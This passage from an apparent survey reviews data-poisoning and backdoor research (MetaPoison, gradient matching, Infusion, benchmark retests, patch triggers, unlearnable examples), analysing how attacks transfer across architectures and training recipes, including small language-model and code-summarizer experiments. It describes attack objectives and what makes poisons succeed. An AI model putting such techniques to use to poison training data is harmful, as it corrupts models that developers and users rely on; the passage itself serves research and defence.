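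### Looking ahead through training

All of these attacks need a feature extractor that exists before the poison arrives. A victim that trains from scratch has none. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem and simulated a little of the victim's training. From a surrogate with weights $\theta_0$, they take two ordinary training steps on data that include the poison, and then adjust the poison:

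$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1),\qquad x_p \leftarrow x_p-\beta\,\nabla_{x_p} Q(\theta_2).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $Q$ is the attacker's objective on the target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The last step changes the pixels so that $Q$ will be a little lower two training steps later.

A poison made this way on one surrogate overfits to that network at that stage of training and has little effect on a network with new random weights. MetaPoison therefore averages the adjustment over 24 surrogates of the same architecture, each at a different stage of training. After every adjustment, the surrogates train for one more epoch (a full pass through the data), and any that reach the last stage restart from new random weights. As a result, the poison has to work early and late in training and from many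 starting points. Poisons made on a single surrogate were ineffective, and success levelled off at about 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates mattered less. Over 100 victim runs, success was 60% with restarts and 51% without.

The surrogates understated how well the poisons would work. Two steps of training never changed the target's label on the average surrogate, and the attacker's objective stopped improving there after about 25 adjustments. On fully trained victims, the small effects accumulated, and success kept rising up to 200 adjustments. Suciu and colleagues' Android experiments had the opposite problem, with attacks that looked strong on the surrogate but failed on the victim.

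The main transfer test used 500 altered pictures of dogs, or 1% of CIFAR-10, as poisons to try to make networks classify one particular bird as a dog. It covered ten target birds, with 30 victim networks per target, all trained from scratch. The three architectures were ConvNetBN, a six-layer convolutional network; VGG13, a deeper network of similar plain design; and ResNet20, which has shortcut connections that skip over layers. ConvNetBN uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network for each batch of images, and VGG13 does not. The table gives the share of victims that classified the bird as a dog.

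| Surrogate | ConvNetBN victim | ResNet20 victim | VGG13 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Using the victim's own architecture as the surrogate sometimes worked worse than using a different one. VGG13 was the worst surrogate for every victim, including VGG13 itself. Poisons made on either of the other networks fooled VGG13 far more often than poisons made on VGG13 did. Huang, Geiping and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may have a regularising effect while the attacker makes the poison, so that poisons from VGG13 fit their surrogate too closely. They advise an attacker to use the strongest surrogate available. In this test that was ResNet20, whose poisons succeeded at least 72% of the time on each of the three victims.

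Another test used ConvNetBN as both surrogate and victim but changed the victim's training settings. The attack succeeded in 95% of runs with the original settings. Success fell to 83% when the learning rate (the step size) was a tenth of the original and rose to 98% when it was twice the original. Batch sizes from 16 to 256, instead of the original 125, gave success rates between 83% and 96%. Weight decay, a form of regularisation, made little difference (94%). Random crops and flips of the training images reduced success the most, to 76%, but the attack's designers were surprised that it still worked that often.

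These figures are less precise than the number of victims suggests. The same surrogate and victim under the same settings scored 95% in one test and 90% in the other. MetaPoison's success varied greatly between target images, so 30 victims for each of ten birds are closer to ten observations than to 300. The networks were also weak by the standards of the time, partly because the default recipe left out crops and flips. ResNet20 reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images.

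A harder test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a classifier on uploaded images without customers being able to see the architecture or training procedure. Poisons made on ResNet20 fooled more than 15% of the AutoML models when as little as 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who could upload many poisoned images for many targets might accept that rate, but it is far below the rates in the table.

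### Matching the target's gradient

MetaPoison required too much computation for large datasets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the amount at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. They estimated that making one poisoned version of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, would take more than 500 days on a single graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

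They begin with what the attacker would do if there were no restrictions, which is to put the target itself into the training data with the wrong label. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled target with respect to the weights. Let $g_p$ be the sum of the corresponding gradients for the poisons, with their correct labels. On a surrogate that has finished training on clean data, the attacker adjusts the poisons to minimise

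$$1-\frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When it is close to 1, a training step on the poisons moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the mislabelled target. This cosine compares two sets of training examples on one network, unlike the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues describe, which compares two networks. The poison transfers if the gradients still point in nearly the same direction at weights the attacker has never seen.

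Geiping and colleagues prove that each training step lowers the attacker's loss if the steps are small enough and the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the victim's whole training gradient stays positive. They acknowledge that assuming the cosine stays positive throughout training is strong, since the attacker optimises the match at only one set of weights. When they measured the average cosine on a poisoned ResNet-18, it stayed positive throughout training, while on clean data it became negative after the first phase.

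They also note that without a limit on pixel changes, the best poison is a copy of the target, because its gradient matches the target's at every set of weights. Relaxing the limit therefore gradually turns an optimised poison into a content-based one.

Ordinary image augmentation greatly reduced the poisons' success at first. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 without augmentation succeeded every time if the victim didn't crop and flip its training images, but only 32.5% of the time if it did. Geiping and colleagues then applied random crops and flips while making the poisons, and success against a victim that did the same rose to 91%. This was as effective as using an ensemble of eight networks and required no extra computation.

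They next compared several objectives under a more realistic recipe than MetaPoison's. Each victim had the same architecture as the surrogate but started with new random weights. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and each figure is an average over ten targets and eight victims per target.

| Objective | Six-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | 79% | 4% |
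| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

Geiping and colleagues conclude that the feature-space objectives work on networks trained from scratch only if the networks are shallow. The comparison is imperfect because attacks using those objectives could change each pixel by up to 32 on the smaller network but only 16 on ResNet-18. However, this difference alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 79% to 4%, since gradient matching did no worse under the same change.

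The test of transfer between architectures used Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which has 100 trials, a 1% poison rate and a pixel limit of 8. The victim networks were again trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues describe MobileNet-V2, a compact network, as similar in design to ResNet-18. VGG11 is a smaller relative of VGG13.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
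|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

With 100 trials, the gap between 45% and 36% could be chance, but the drop to 8% is too large to be. Using four copies of ResNet-18 seems to have helped against a new ResNet-18 but did not help against VGG11, so an ensemble of different seeds cannot replace an ensemble of different architectures. The last row shows that one set of poisoned images can fool three kinds of network. But the attacker had copies of all three while making the images, so the 35% on VGG11 is not evidence of transfer to an unknown architecture.

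On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues made poisons with publicly available pretrained networks instead of training a surrogate. Poisoning 0.05% of the images, with a pixel limit of 8, fooled a new ResNet-18 in 80% of runs. They then tested poisons from several architectures on networks of other designs, using no knowledge of the victim, a poison rate of 0.1%, and a pixel limit of 16. Poisons from one architecture did cause the intended error in others, which shows that transfer happens at ImageNet scale. But each pair had only ten runs, with one victim per run, which is too few to rank the pairs. If the true success rate were 50%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

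The attack also worked when Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the poisoned ImageNet training set, with all five victim networks still making the intended error. With 70% removed, three of the five did. An attacker who posts pictures online would need this robustness because they can't control which ones a developer collects.

Cloud AutoML was again the hardest victim to poison. With poisons made on ResNet-18 for one ImageNet target, at a pixel limit of 32, the attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them. So the poison changed the model every time, but usually not enough to make the attacker's label the top prediction.

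### Why some pairs transfer unevenly

MetaPoison's poisons succeeded in 85% of cases when made on ResNet20 and used against VGG13, but in 26% when made on VGG13 and used against ResNet20. Neither the similarity between the two networks nor the alignment of their gradients can explain that difference, because both are the same in either direction. It has to come from the other factors in Demontis and colleagues' account, the quality of the surrogate and the vulnerability of the victim. VGG13 was a poor surrogate and was easy to poison.

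In *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, VGG11 was the hardest of three victims to fool with poisons made on ResNet-18, so VGG networks are not always easy to fool. The two papers' experiments differed in too many ways to identify the cause. MetaPoison used 24 surrogates, allowed small colour shifts on top of the usual pixel changes, tested a single pair of classes and trained its victims without crops and flips. *Witches' Brew* used one to four surrogates and trained its victims with crops and flips. A success rate for a pair of architectures is therefore a poor guide to how the same pair will behave under another attack or training recipe.

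The polytope attack failed on GoogLeNet, and gradient matching failed on VGG11, when the surrogates included no network of that kind. Adding VGG11 to the surrogates largely fixed the second failure, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could try to cover the common ones in the same way. Each added architecture requires more computation, though, and the victim may still use a new design that the surrogates don't cover.

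### Infusion: editing images the model already learns from

A more recent attack takes its poisoning gradient from influence functions. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) trained a very small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For a given test image and wrong class, they estimated which 100 training images (0.2% of the training data) most influenced the network's probability for that class, and altered those images slightly. They kept the labels the same, and the edited images could come from any class.

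The poisoning gradient gives the direction of each edit, which is chosen to raise the log-probability of the wrong class. Rosser and colleagues add damping and use an approximation to the Hessian that is practical to compute for large networks. The calculation does not optimize for transfer, and it uses a single surrogate at one set of weights rather than an ensemble. A poison could transfer to another network only if both networks respond to the same features of the edited images.

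Rosser and colleagues then went back to the network from the end of the ninth epoch and repeated the tenth with the edited images. In all 2,000 combinations of test image and class, the probability of the chosen class rose, by 23 percentage points on average. The chosen class was the network's top prediction in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% after it. The starting figure was 10% because they tried all ten classes for each image, including the one the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 cases, the prediction changed to the chosen class 547 times, or 30%.

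Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect of the edits depended on their direction. Replacing the same 100 images with mislabelled copies of the test image worked better than Infusion on average, although Infusion came close in some cases. This is a content-based poison, and anyone inspecting the data would see the same picture 100 times with the wrong label.

Rosser and colleagues tested transfer between the small ResNet and a simple convolutional network (CNN) trained with a different optimiser. They made poisons on each network and tried them on both, using three test images for each of the 100 combinations of true and chosen class. The effect was strong and consistent when surrogate and victim had the same architecture. Across architectures it was weaker and uneven, and Rosser and colleagues report that it caused the intended misclassification only occasionally.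 Poisons made on the CNN generally worked better on the ResNet than the reverse, and some class combinations transferred far better than others.

In the cross-architecture tests, the probability of the chosen class frequently rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for random noise. In a few cases, the increase was almost as large as within one architecture. But these figures describe the best of the three test images for each combination of classes, so the poisons typically lost more of their effect in transfer than the figures suggest. The abstract concludes that one poisoned dataset might affect many independently trained models. These results support the narrower claim that it affects some of them, for some targets.

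The short retraining also matters, because influence functions are most accurate for small changes to an existing model, such as one more epoch of training on a nearly finished network. When Rosser and colleagues restarted training from earlier points, up to a full ten epochs from scratch, the effect generally shrank. A developer who trains a different architecture on the poisoned data would normally start from scratch. Six years earlier, MetaPoison and gradient matching had succeeded under this harder condition, although they altered five times as large a share of CIFAR-10.

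Rosser and colleagues also made two preliminary attempts on language models, but neither tested transfer between architectures. The first used a transformer with about 4.8 million weights, trained on 30,000 examples of a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tried to make the model apply a different shift from the one in its instructions. To do this, they altered 100 examples by changing the numbers that represent the letters inside the model rather than the letters themselves. A real attacker could not do this. In the case they describe in detail, the probability of the chosen wrong shift rose more than that of any other, but the model still gave the right answer a high probability.

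Results also depended on the length of the alphabet. With 26 letters, the attack worked better for instructed shifts that share a factor with 26. Success was lower and more uniform with 29 letters, a prime number. This pattern suggests that the attack exploits how the model already represents the cipher. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies what a model has already learned. This would limit transfer too, since the poison would have little to amplify in a victim model that lacks the relevant tendency.

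The second attempt used a model with about 8 million weights, trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. This time the attack edited actual text to make the model favour one animal word where another belonged. It changed about 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of 100 stories, and the model repeated only its last 1,000 training steps. Over 90 pairs of words, the chosen animal gained significantly more probability than the eight animals that were neither chosen nor correct, but the ranking of the words changed at only 0.1% of positions. Some of the edited stories were also visibly garbled, so the attack was less stealthy than it had been with images.

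Rosser and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker effect, including less accurate influence estimates, the difficulty of optimising over whole words and the smaller share of poisoned data. They write that there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining or later training stages.

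## Why do poisons fail when the training recipe changes?

A poison can fail because of the victim's training settings alone, even on the architecture it was made for. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration in 2020 and 2021 by retesting four published attacks under common conditions. Two were targeted attacks, feature collision and convex polytope. The other two were backdoors that used correctly labelled training pictures and a small patch as the trigger. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts pictures so that their content is hard for a network to recognise, then adds the patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker gives ordinary-looking pictures the features of patched ones, so the patch never appears in the training data.

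The original tests of these attacks had little in common. The feature collision test fine-tuned all layers of a variant of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. The polytope attack test trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, on 500 images. The clean-label backdoor test trained the victim model from scratch, and the hidden-trigger backdoor test retrained the last layer of another AlexNet variant. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced each set-up on CIFAR-10 and then varied it. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with standard errors of at most 5 percentage points.

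| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Flips and crops, Adam | 42% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Flips and crops, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Network pretrained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

Most of these failures can be traced to the assumption that the poison will have the same features during the victim's training as it had when the attacker crafted it. A feature-space attack chooses the poison $x_p$ so that $\phi(x_p)$ lies in the right place relative to the target's features, where $\phi$ is the surrogate's feature extractor. The victim instead trains on $\phi_k(a(x_p))$, where $a$ is a random flip or crop and $\phi_k$ is the victim's extractor at training step $k$. Augmentation introduces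 $a$, a different pretrained network replaces $\phi$, and training every layer makes $\phi_k$ change from step to step.

### Flips, crops and the optimiser

The perturbation in a poisoned image is a pattern tuned pixel by pixel. Flipping the image reverses the pattern, and cropping it shifts the pattern or cuts part of it off, so the network may compute quite different features from the result. The clean-label backdoor, which fell from 86% to 1%, had the further weakness that a flip moves its patch from the right-hand corner to the left.

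For the attacks on pretrained networks, this is probably only part of the explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding the flips and crops to the pretraining, which also raised test accuracy from 74% to at least 82% for feature collision's AlexNet and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues had already suggested that networks that generalise better can learn to distinguish the poisons from the target's class.

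The attacks are just as sensitive to such changes in the target picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped only the target at test time, feature collision succeeded in 7% of trials and the polytope attack in 40%. An attacker who wants a system to misread a physical object can't count on the camera taking the exact picture used to make the poison.

They also conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. Their figures support this only for the polytope attack, whose success fell from 37% to 12% (the main text gives 19%) when training changed from Adam to SGD, with flips and crops in both cases. Feature collision's success rose from 42% to 51%, which could be chance. The two backdoors had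 used SGD from the start, so the optimiser can't explain why their success rates collapsed.

### Fine-tuning on data the network has not seen

A developer usually fine-tunes a pretrained network on new data. In the original tests of feature collision, the polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the fine-tuning images came from the pretraining set. Schwarzschild and colleagues removed this overlap by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after pretraining it on CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. The attacker still knew the pretrained network. Three of the four attacks did worse than in their original set-ups, and the researchers suggest that transfer learning on new data may be less vulnerable.

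For two of the three, however, the comparison changes both the network and the data. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor were originally tested on AlexNet variants. On a ResNet-18 with overlapping data, their success rates were already down to 4% and 18%. Without overlap they reached 16% and 25%, which is no worse, so the change of network explains their decline at least as well as the change of data. The clean-label backdoor's success rate did fall on the same architecture, from 80% to 2%. It was designed for training from scratch, where the network can learn to detect the patch. An extractor pretrained on other images may barely respond to the patch.

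The polytope attack still succeeded in all 100 trials. It needs a linear classifier on top of a fixed extractor that the attacker knows, and this test provided both. The extractor doesn't have to be trained on the classes involved, and the attack may even be easier if it wasn't. The CIFAR-100 networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues list were all trained with SGD, flips and crops, the same recipe that cut the attack's success rate to 12% on a CIFAR-10 extractor. A network pretrained on CIFAR-10 has already learned to place the features of frogs and ships far apart, unlike one pretrained on CIFAR-100, where a fine-tuned classifier reached only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Surrounding a frog with altered ships should be easier when the two classes lie closer together. This explanation fits both results, but Schwarzschild and colleagues don't test it.

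Conditions in that test also favored the attacker, who could change pixel values by up to 25.5 out of 255 and poison 1% of a very small dataset.

### The same conditions for every attack

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested them under the same conditions. Pixel changes could not exceed 8, and victims trained with SGD and augmented their data with flips and crops. In the fine-tuning tests, the attacker received a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and poisoned 25 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The victim's frozen feature extractor was either that ResNet-18 or one the attacker had not seen, a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. In the from-scratch tests, the attacker poisoned 500 of 50,000 images, and the figure averages all three architectures. The comparison also included two newer attacks, *Bullseye Polytope* and gradient matching.

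| Attack | Known extractor | Unknown extractor | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | 85% | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 10% | 3% |

*Bullseye Polytope* gives the clearest evidence that a poison's success depends on the victim model's features. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 9% when only the victim's feature extractor changed.

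Training from scratch is even harder for feature-space attacks because the victim has no fixed features to target. Over 200 epochs, the network trains on each altered ship image, labelled "ship", about 200 times alongside ordinary ships. It can learn features that group the altered and ordinary ships together and keep the target frog separate. Feature collision and the polytope attack never succeeded in 100 trials against a new ResNet-18, even though the surrogate had the same architecture.

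Full retraining makes feature-space attacks much less reliable on CIFAR-10, but they can still succeed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, *Bullseye Polytope* fooled a VGG16 trained from scratch in 44% of trials, compared with 32% for gradient matching. With only 25 trials, it is uncertain which attack is stronger, but *Bullseye Polytope* clearly worked. The clean VGG16 reached only 59% accuracy, so many targets may already have been close to another class.

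### A larger dataset with the same share of poison

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested each attack in its original set-up with 1% poison, while increasing the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images.

| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
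| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

In tests on 500 images, the polytope attack appeared strongest and the clean-label backdoor harmless, but at 50,000 images the ranking was reversed. The backdoor had little effect up to 20,000 images, then its success rate rose steeply, perhaps because its victim model trained from scratch and needed many examples to learn the patch. The polytope attack may have weakened because each enlargement of the dataset also added clean images that resemble the target and carry its true label. Schwarzschild and colleagues establish the trends but not these causes.

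The trends changed again under the benchmark's common conditions, where the polytope attack's success peaked at 33% with 25 poisons and fell to 4% with 500, while feature collision varied between 2% and 23% with no clear direction. Feature collision responded more predictably when the number of poisons rose in a dataset of fixed size. With a known extractor and 2,500 images, its success rose from 23% with 50 poisons to 93% with 250, while the polytope attack reached only 49%. But 250 poisons are a tenth of the data. In a check of Google Images, no single website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any CIFAR-10 class, so few attackers could control that much of a scraped dataset.

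### Why visible triggers survive more changes

Suppose an attacker stamps the same square on pictures of many different things and labels them all "ship". The square is then the only feature those pictures share that predicts the label, so any learner that can detect it can reduce its training loss by using it. Unlike an attacker who optimises a perturbation, this attacker doesn't need a surrogate model.

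*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested this simple kind of backdoor on logistic regression, linear SVMs and random forests. The classifiers were trained on 8,000 small greyscale images of digits or clothing, 5% to 20% of which carried a white square and a false label. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every case. Random forests were among the most vulnerable, although the optimised poisons of Demontis and colleagues had barely affected them.

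Deep networks are less uniform. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained architectures on flower photographs and on CIFAR-10. They replaced 10% of one class (roughly 2% of the flower data and 1% of CIFAR-10) with mislabelled pictures that carried a trigger. The two faintest triggers covered the whole picture. One was a wave of light and dark stripes, and the other was a "low-variance" pattern built from directions in which the training images hardly differ. Each table cell gives the attack's success on flowers, then on CIFAR-10.

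| Trigger | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, fixed place | 75%, 74% | 65%, 74% | 33%, 67% |
| Black square, random place | 64%, 61% | 58%, 53% | 15%, 43% |
| Faint stripes | 24%, 90% | 18%, 63% | 14%, 79% |
| Low-variance pattern | 26%, 55% | 6%, 6% | 12%, 16% |

All three networks learned the fixed square to some extent, but the low-variance pattern had a substantial effect only on ResNet-50. Nobody had tuned the square to any network, so the differences in its row reflect how readily each network learned it under this recipe rather than how well it matched a surrogate. A square in a random place still worked in most cases, which suggests why a visible trigger can still work after augmentation moves it.

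*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) tested flips and crops against a backdoor in a 110-layer residual network, using a small L-shaped trigger and false labels. These augmentations alone did not stop the backdoor. Granziol also looked for the pixel changes that most affected the trained network's loss. Without augmentation, these changes formed the trigger in its original place. With augmentation, the trigger sometimes appeared elsewhere in the image, so the network had apparently learned to recognize it in more than one position.

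Augmentation combined with a strong penalty on the loss's sensitivity to pixel changes stopped the backdoor at first. At a poison rate of 2%, the backdoor's success rate was 6.6% after 90 epochs, but clean accuracy fell considerably, to 75%. After 450 epochs with the same penalty, clean accuracy had risen to 79% and the backdoor's success rate to 71%. A defence that seems to work after a short training run may therefore only delay the backdoor.

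A visible patch is not enough to make a poison work, since the clean-label backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time under augmentation. When the labels are correct, the network can learn from the rest of the image instead of the patch, unless the attacker's distortion hides the content. The patch's design also mattered. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with the hidden-trigger attack's patch at the same size, success fell from 86% to 2%.

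More recent measurements show a similar division between simple and subtle triggers. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested ten backdoors on four image datasets. On a ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate, a plain patch with false labels succeeded essentially every time, and at 0.3% it succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases. At 0.3%, a trigger that slightly reduces the number of colours succeeded 88% of the time on CIFAR-100 but at most 5% of the time on two datasets of larger images. That trigger and one that warps the image also lost much of their effect on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

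Training settings can defeat even a backdoor that needs no surrogate. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) covers language models that write short descriptions of code. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% when the models updated their weights after every example to under 5% when they used batches of 32. The proposed reason is that a poisoned example alone in its batch determines the whole update, whereas in a larger batch its gradient is averaged with those of clean examples. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, and one of the three models did very poorly on its ordinary task at batch size 32, so part of the drop may come from too little training.

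Developers can also add a training stage. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on a smaller clean dataset, no combination in the table had a success rate above 18%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Some stronger versions of the whole-picture triggers survived, however. Adding penalties during the original training helped less. The best of the four penalties, which keeps pictures of the same class together in feature space, lowered the fixed square's average success rate on flowers from 82% to 51%.

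### Attacks that allow for the recipe

An attacker who expects augmentation or retraining can allow for it when making the poison. Geiping and colleagues did this for gradient matching with random crops and flips, and MetaPoison did it with restarted surrogates. The original tests of feature collision, the polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor omitted augmentation. The clean-label backdoor paper considered it, but the set-up that Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced did not include it. The failures under augmentation in the 2020–21 retest therefore don't show how well these attacks would work if they were adapted to it. Gradient matching was already the exception in the from-scratch column.

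Differentially private training is one recipe that remains difficult for these attacks. It limits the influence of any single example, partly by adding noise to the gradients. Geiping and colleagues found that it could reduce gradient matching's success rate to below 15%, but only when it also lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, retested the benchmark's attacks with far more trials. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by gradient matching and trained new ResNet-18s from scratch. Success averaged 79% across the 900 combinations of 100 plane pictures and nine wrong classes, but it varied widely. The attack succeeded in all eight training runs for 59% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17%.

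The hard targets were pictures that clean networks classified correctly from early in training and in nearly every run. The poisoning success rate was 47% for the 50 planes that networks learned most consistently and 94% for the 50 they learned least consistently. A clean network's confidence at the end of training did not distinguish the two groups. On VGG-13, the success rates for the most consistent targets were only 9% and 22% for two chosen classes, compared with 100% for the least consistent targets. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where Xu and colleagues think the networks had too few examples per class to learn stable predictions.

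In these tests, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training scheme. For unknown networks, Xu and colleagues cite the severe drop in the earlier benchmark and do not measure it again. Their results also affect how to read older tests of transfer, many of which used only ten targets. If a few of those targets were hard to attack, they could shift the success rate more than the change of recipe does, so a fair comparison needs the same targets under both recipes.

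## Do unlearnable examples survive a different learning algorithm?

Most unlearnable examples stop working when the victim uses a learning algorithm that their maker didn't plan for. A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 with Huang, Ma and colleagues' noise reaches only 18% to 33% accuracy, depending on who runs the test. The same network reaches about 88% if it first learns from the images without their labels, and 53% to 89% with adversarial training, depending partly on the strength of that training. A few newer poisons work against several algorithms. The victims discussed here train from scratch. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) examine pretrained weights, which are a separate weakness.

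### Two ways to make data unlearnable

Let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation added to image $x_i$, whose label is $y_i$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the limit on the change to each pixel, usually 8/255. Huang, Ma and colleagues' method, error minimisation, solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the surrogate and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. The maker alternates between training the surrogate on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower the loss further. With the usual classification loss, an image pushes on the score of its correct class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that class. An image with $p=0.99$ therefore pushes a fiftieth as hard as one with $p=0.5$. If the perturbation alone brings $p$ close to 1, the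 network has almost no reason to learn what is in the picture.

The other approach, targeted adversarial poisoning, uses a surrogate $\theta_0$ that has finished training on clean data. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i \ell\big(f_{\theta_0}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i+K\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

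where $y_i+K$ is another class, chosen by shifting every label the same number of places. Suppose the shift turns "cat" into "dog". Each cat picture gets faint features that the surrogate associates with dogs, but keeps its label. A victim that relies on those features learns to call them "cat", and then misclassifies real dogs. An untargeted version simply raises the loss on the correct label.

Researchers often explain both kinds as shortcuts, simple patterns that predict the label so well that the network ignores everything else. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, argue that this explanation is incomplete, because some effective methods produce perturbations that a linear classifier can't separate by class. They measured the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for poisoned ones, roughly how much one set reveals about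 the other. Across the poisons they tested, larger drops in mutual information tended to accompany larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). On this account, a poison works when the network's features for poisoned images reveal little about its features for clean ones, and that depends on how the network learns its features.

### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning trains a feature extractor without labels. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey. It then trains the network to give the two views similar features and to give views of different pictures different ones. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the loss for a view with features $z_i$ is

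$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z_i'$ is the other view of the same picture, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam are related algorithms. Afterwards the developer freezes the extractor and uses labels only to train a linear classifier on top of it.

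A pattern that all ship pictures share is very useful to a network trained to output "ship", but much less useful to one trained to tell each ship picture from the other ships in the batch. The random colour changes and crops may also damage the pattern. If the extractor's features don't depend on the pattern, they will be similar for poisoned and clean pictures, and a linear classifier trained on the poisoned pictures will also work on clean ones.

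Wang, Zhu and Gao checked this by measuring how much clean and poisoned data differed in two properties of SimCLR's features, the average distance between two views of the same picture and how evenly the features spread out. For Huang, Ma and colleagues' noise, the differences were only 0.05 and 0.03, and the victim model reached 89% accuracy. Across 16 poisons, larger differences went with lower victim accuracy (correlations of −0.82 and −0.88).

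Contrastive Poisoning targets contrastive learning by replacing the classification loss in the first objective with the contrastive loss, so it needs no labels. However, it may not affect a model trained with labels. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that poisons transfer poorly in both directions between supervised and contrastive learning, and added a term to Contrastive Poisoning that makes the perturbations easier to separate by class.

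### Transferable Poisoning

*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) compares these poisons on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with five learning algorithms: ordinary supervised training, SimSiam, SimCLR, supervised contrastive learning (which treats all pictures of a class as matching) and FixMatch (which learns from a few labelled pictures and guesses labels for the rest). The table gives accuracy on clean test images, so a lower number means a stronger poison.

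| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | FixMatch | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Error-minimising | 26% | 87% | 32% | 88% | 88% |
| Targeted adversarial | 7% | 19% | 25% | 57% | 60% |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 93% | 94% | 95% | 29% | 33% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 29% | 84% | 33% | 47% | 47% |
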